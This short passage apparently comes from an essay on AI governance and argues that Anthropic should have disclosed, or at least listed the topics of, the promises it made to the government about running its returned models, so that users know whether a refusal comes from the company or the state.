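Anthropic had more to explain when the models returned, because it had made promises to the government about how it would run them, and these affected people who had no part in the talks. If secrecy rules prevented it from publishing the promises, it could have said so and listed the topics they covered. A user who asks why her model now refuses a task should be able to find out whether Anthropic chose the limit or the government demanded it, so that she knows where to complain.
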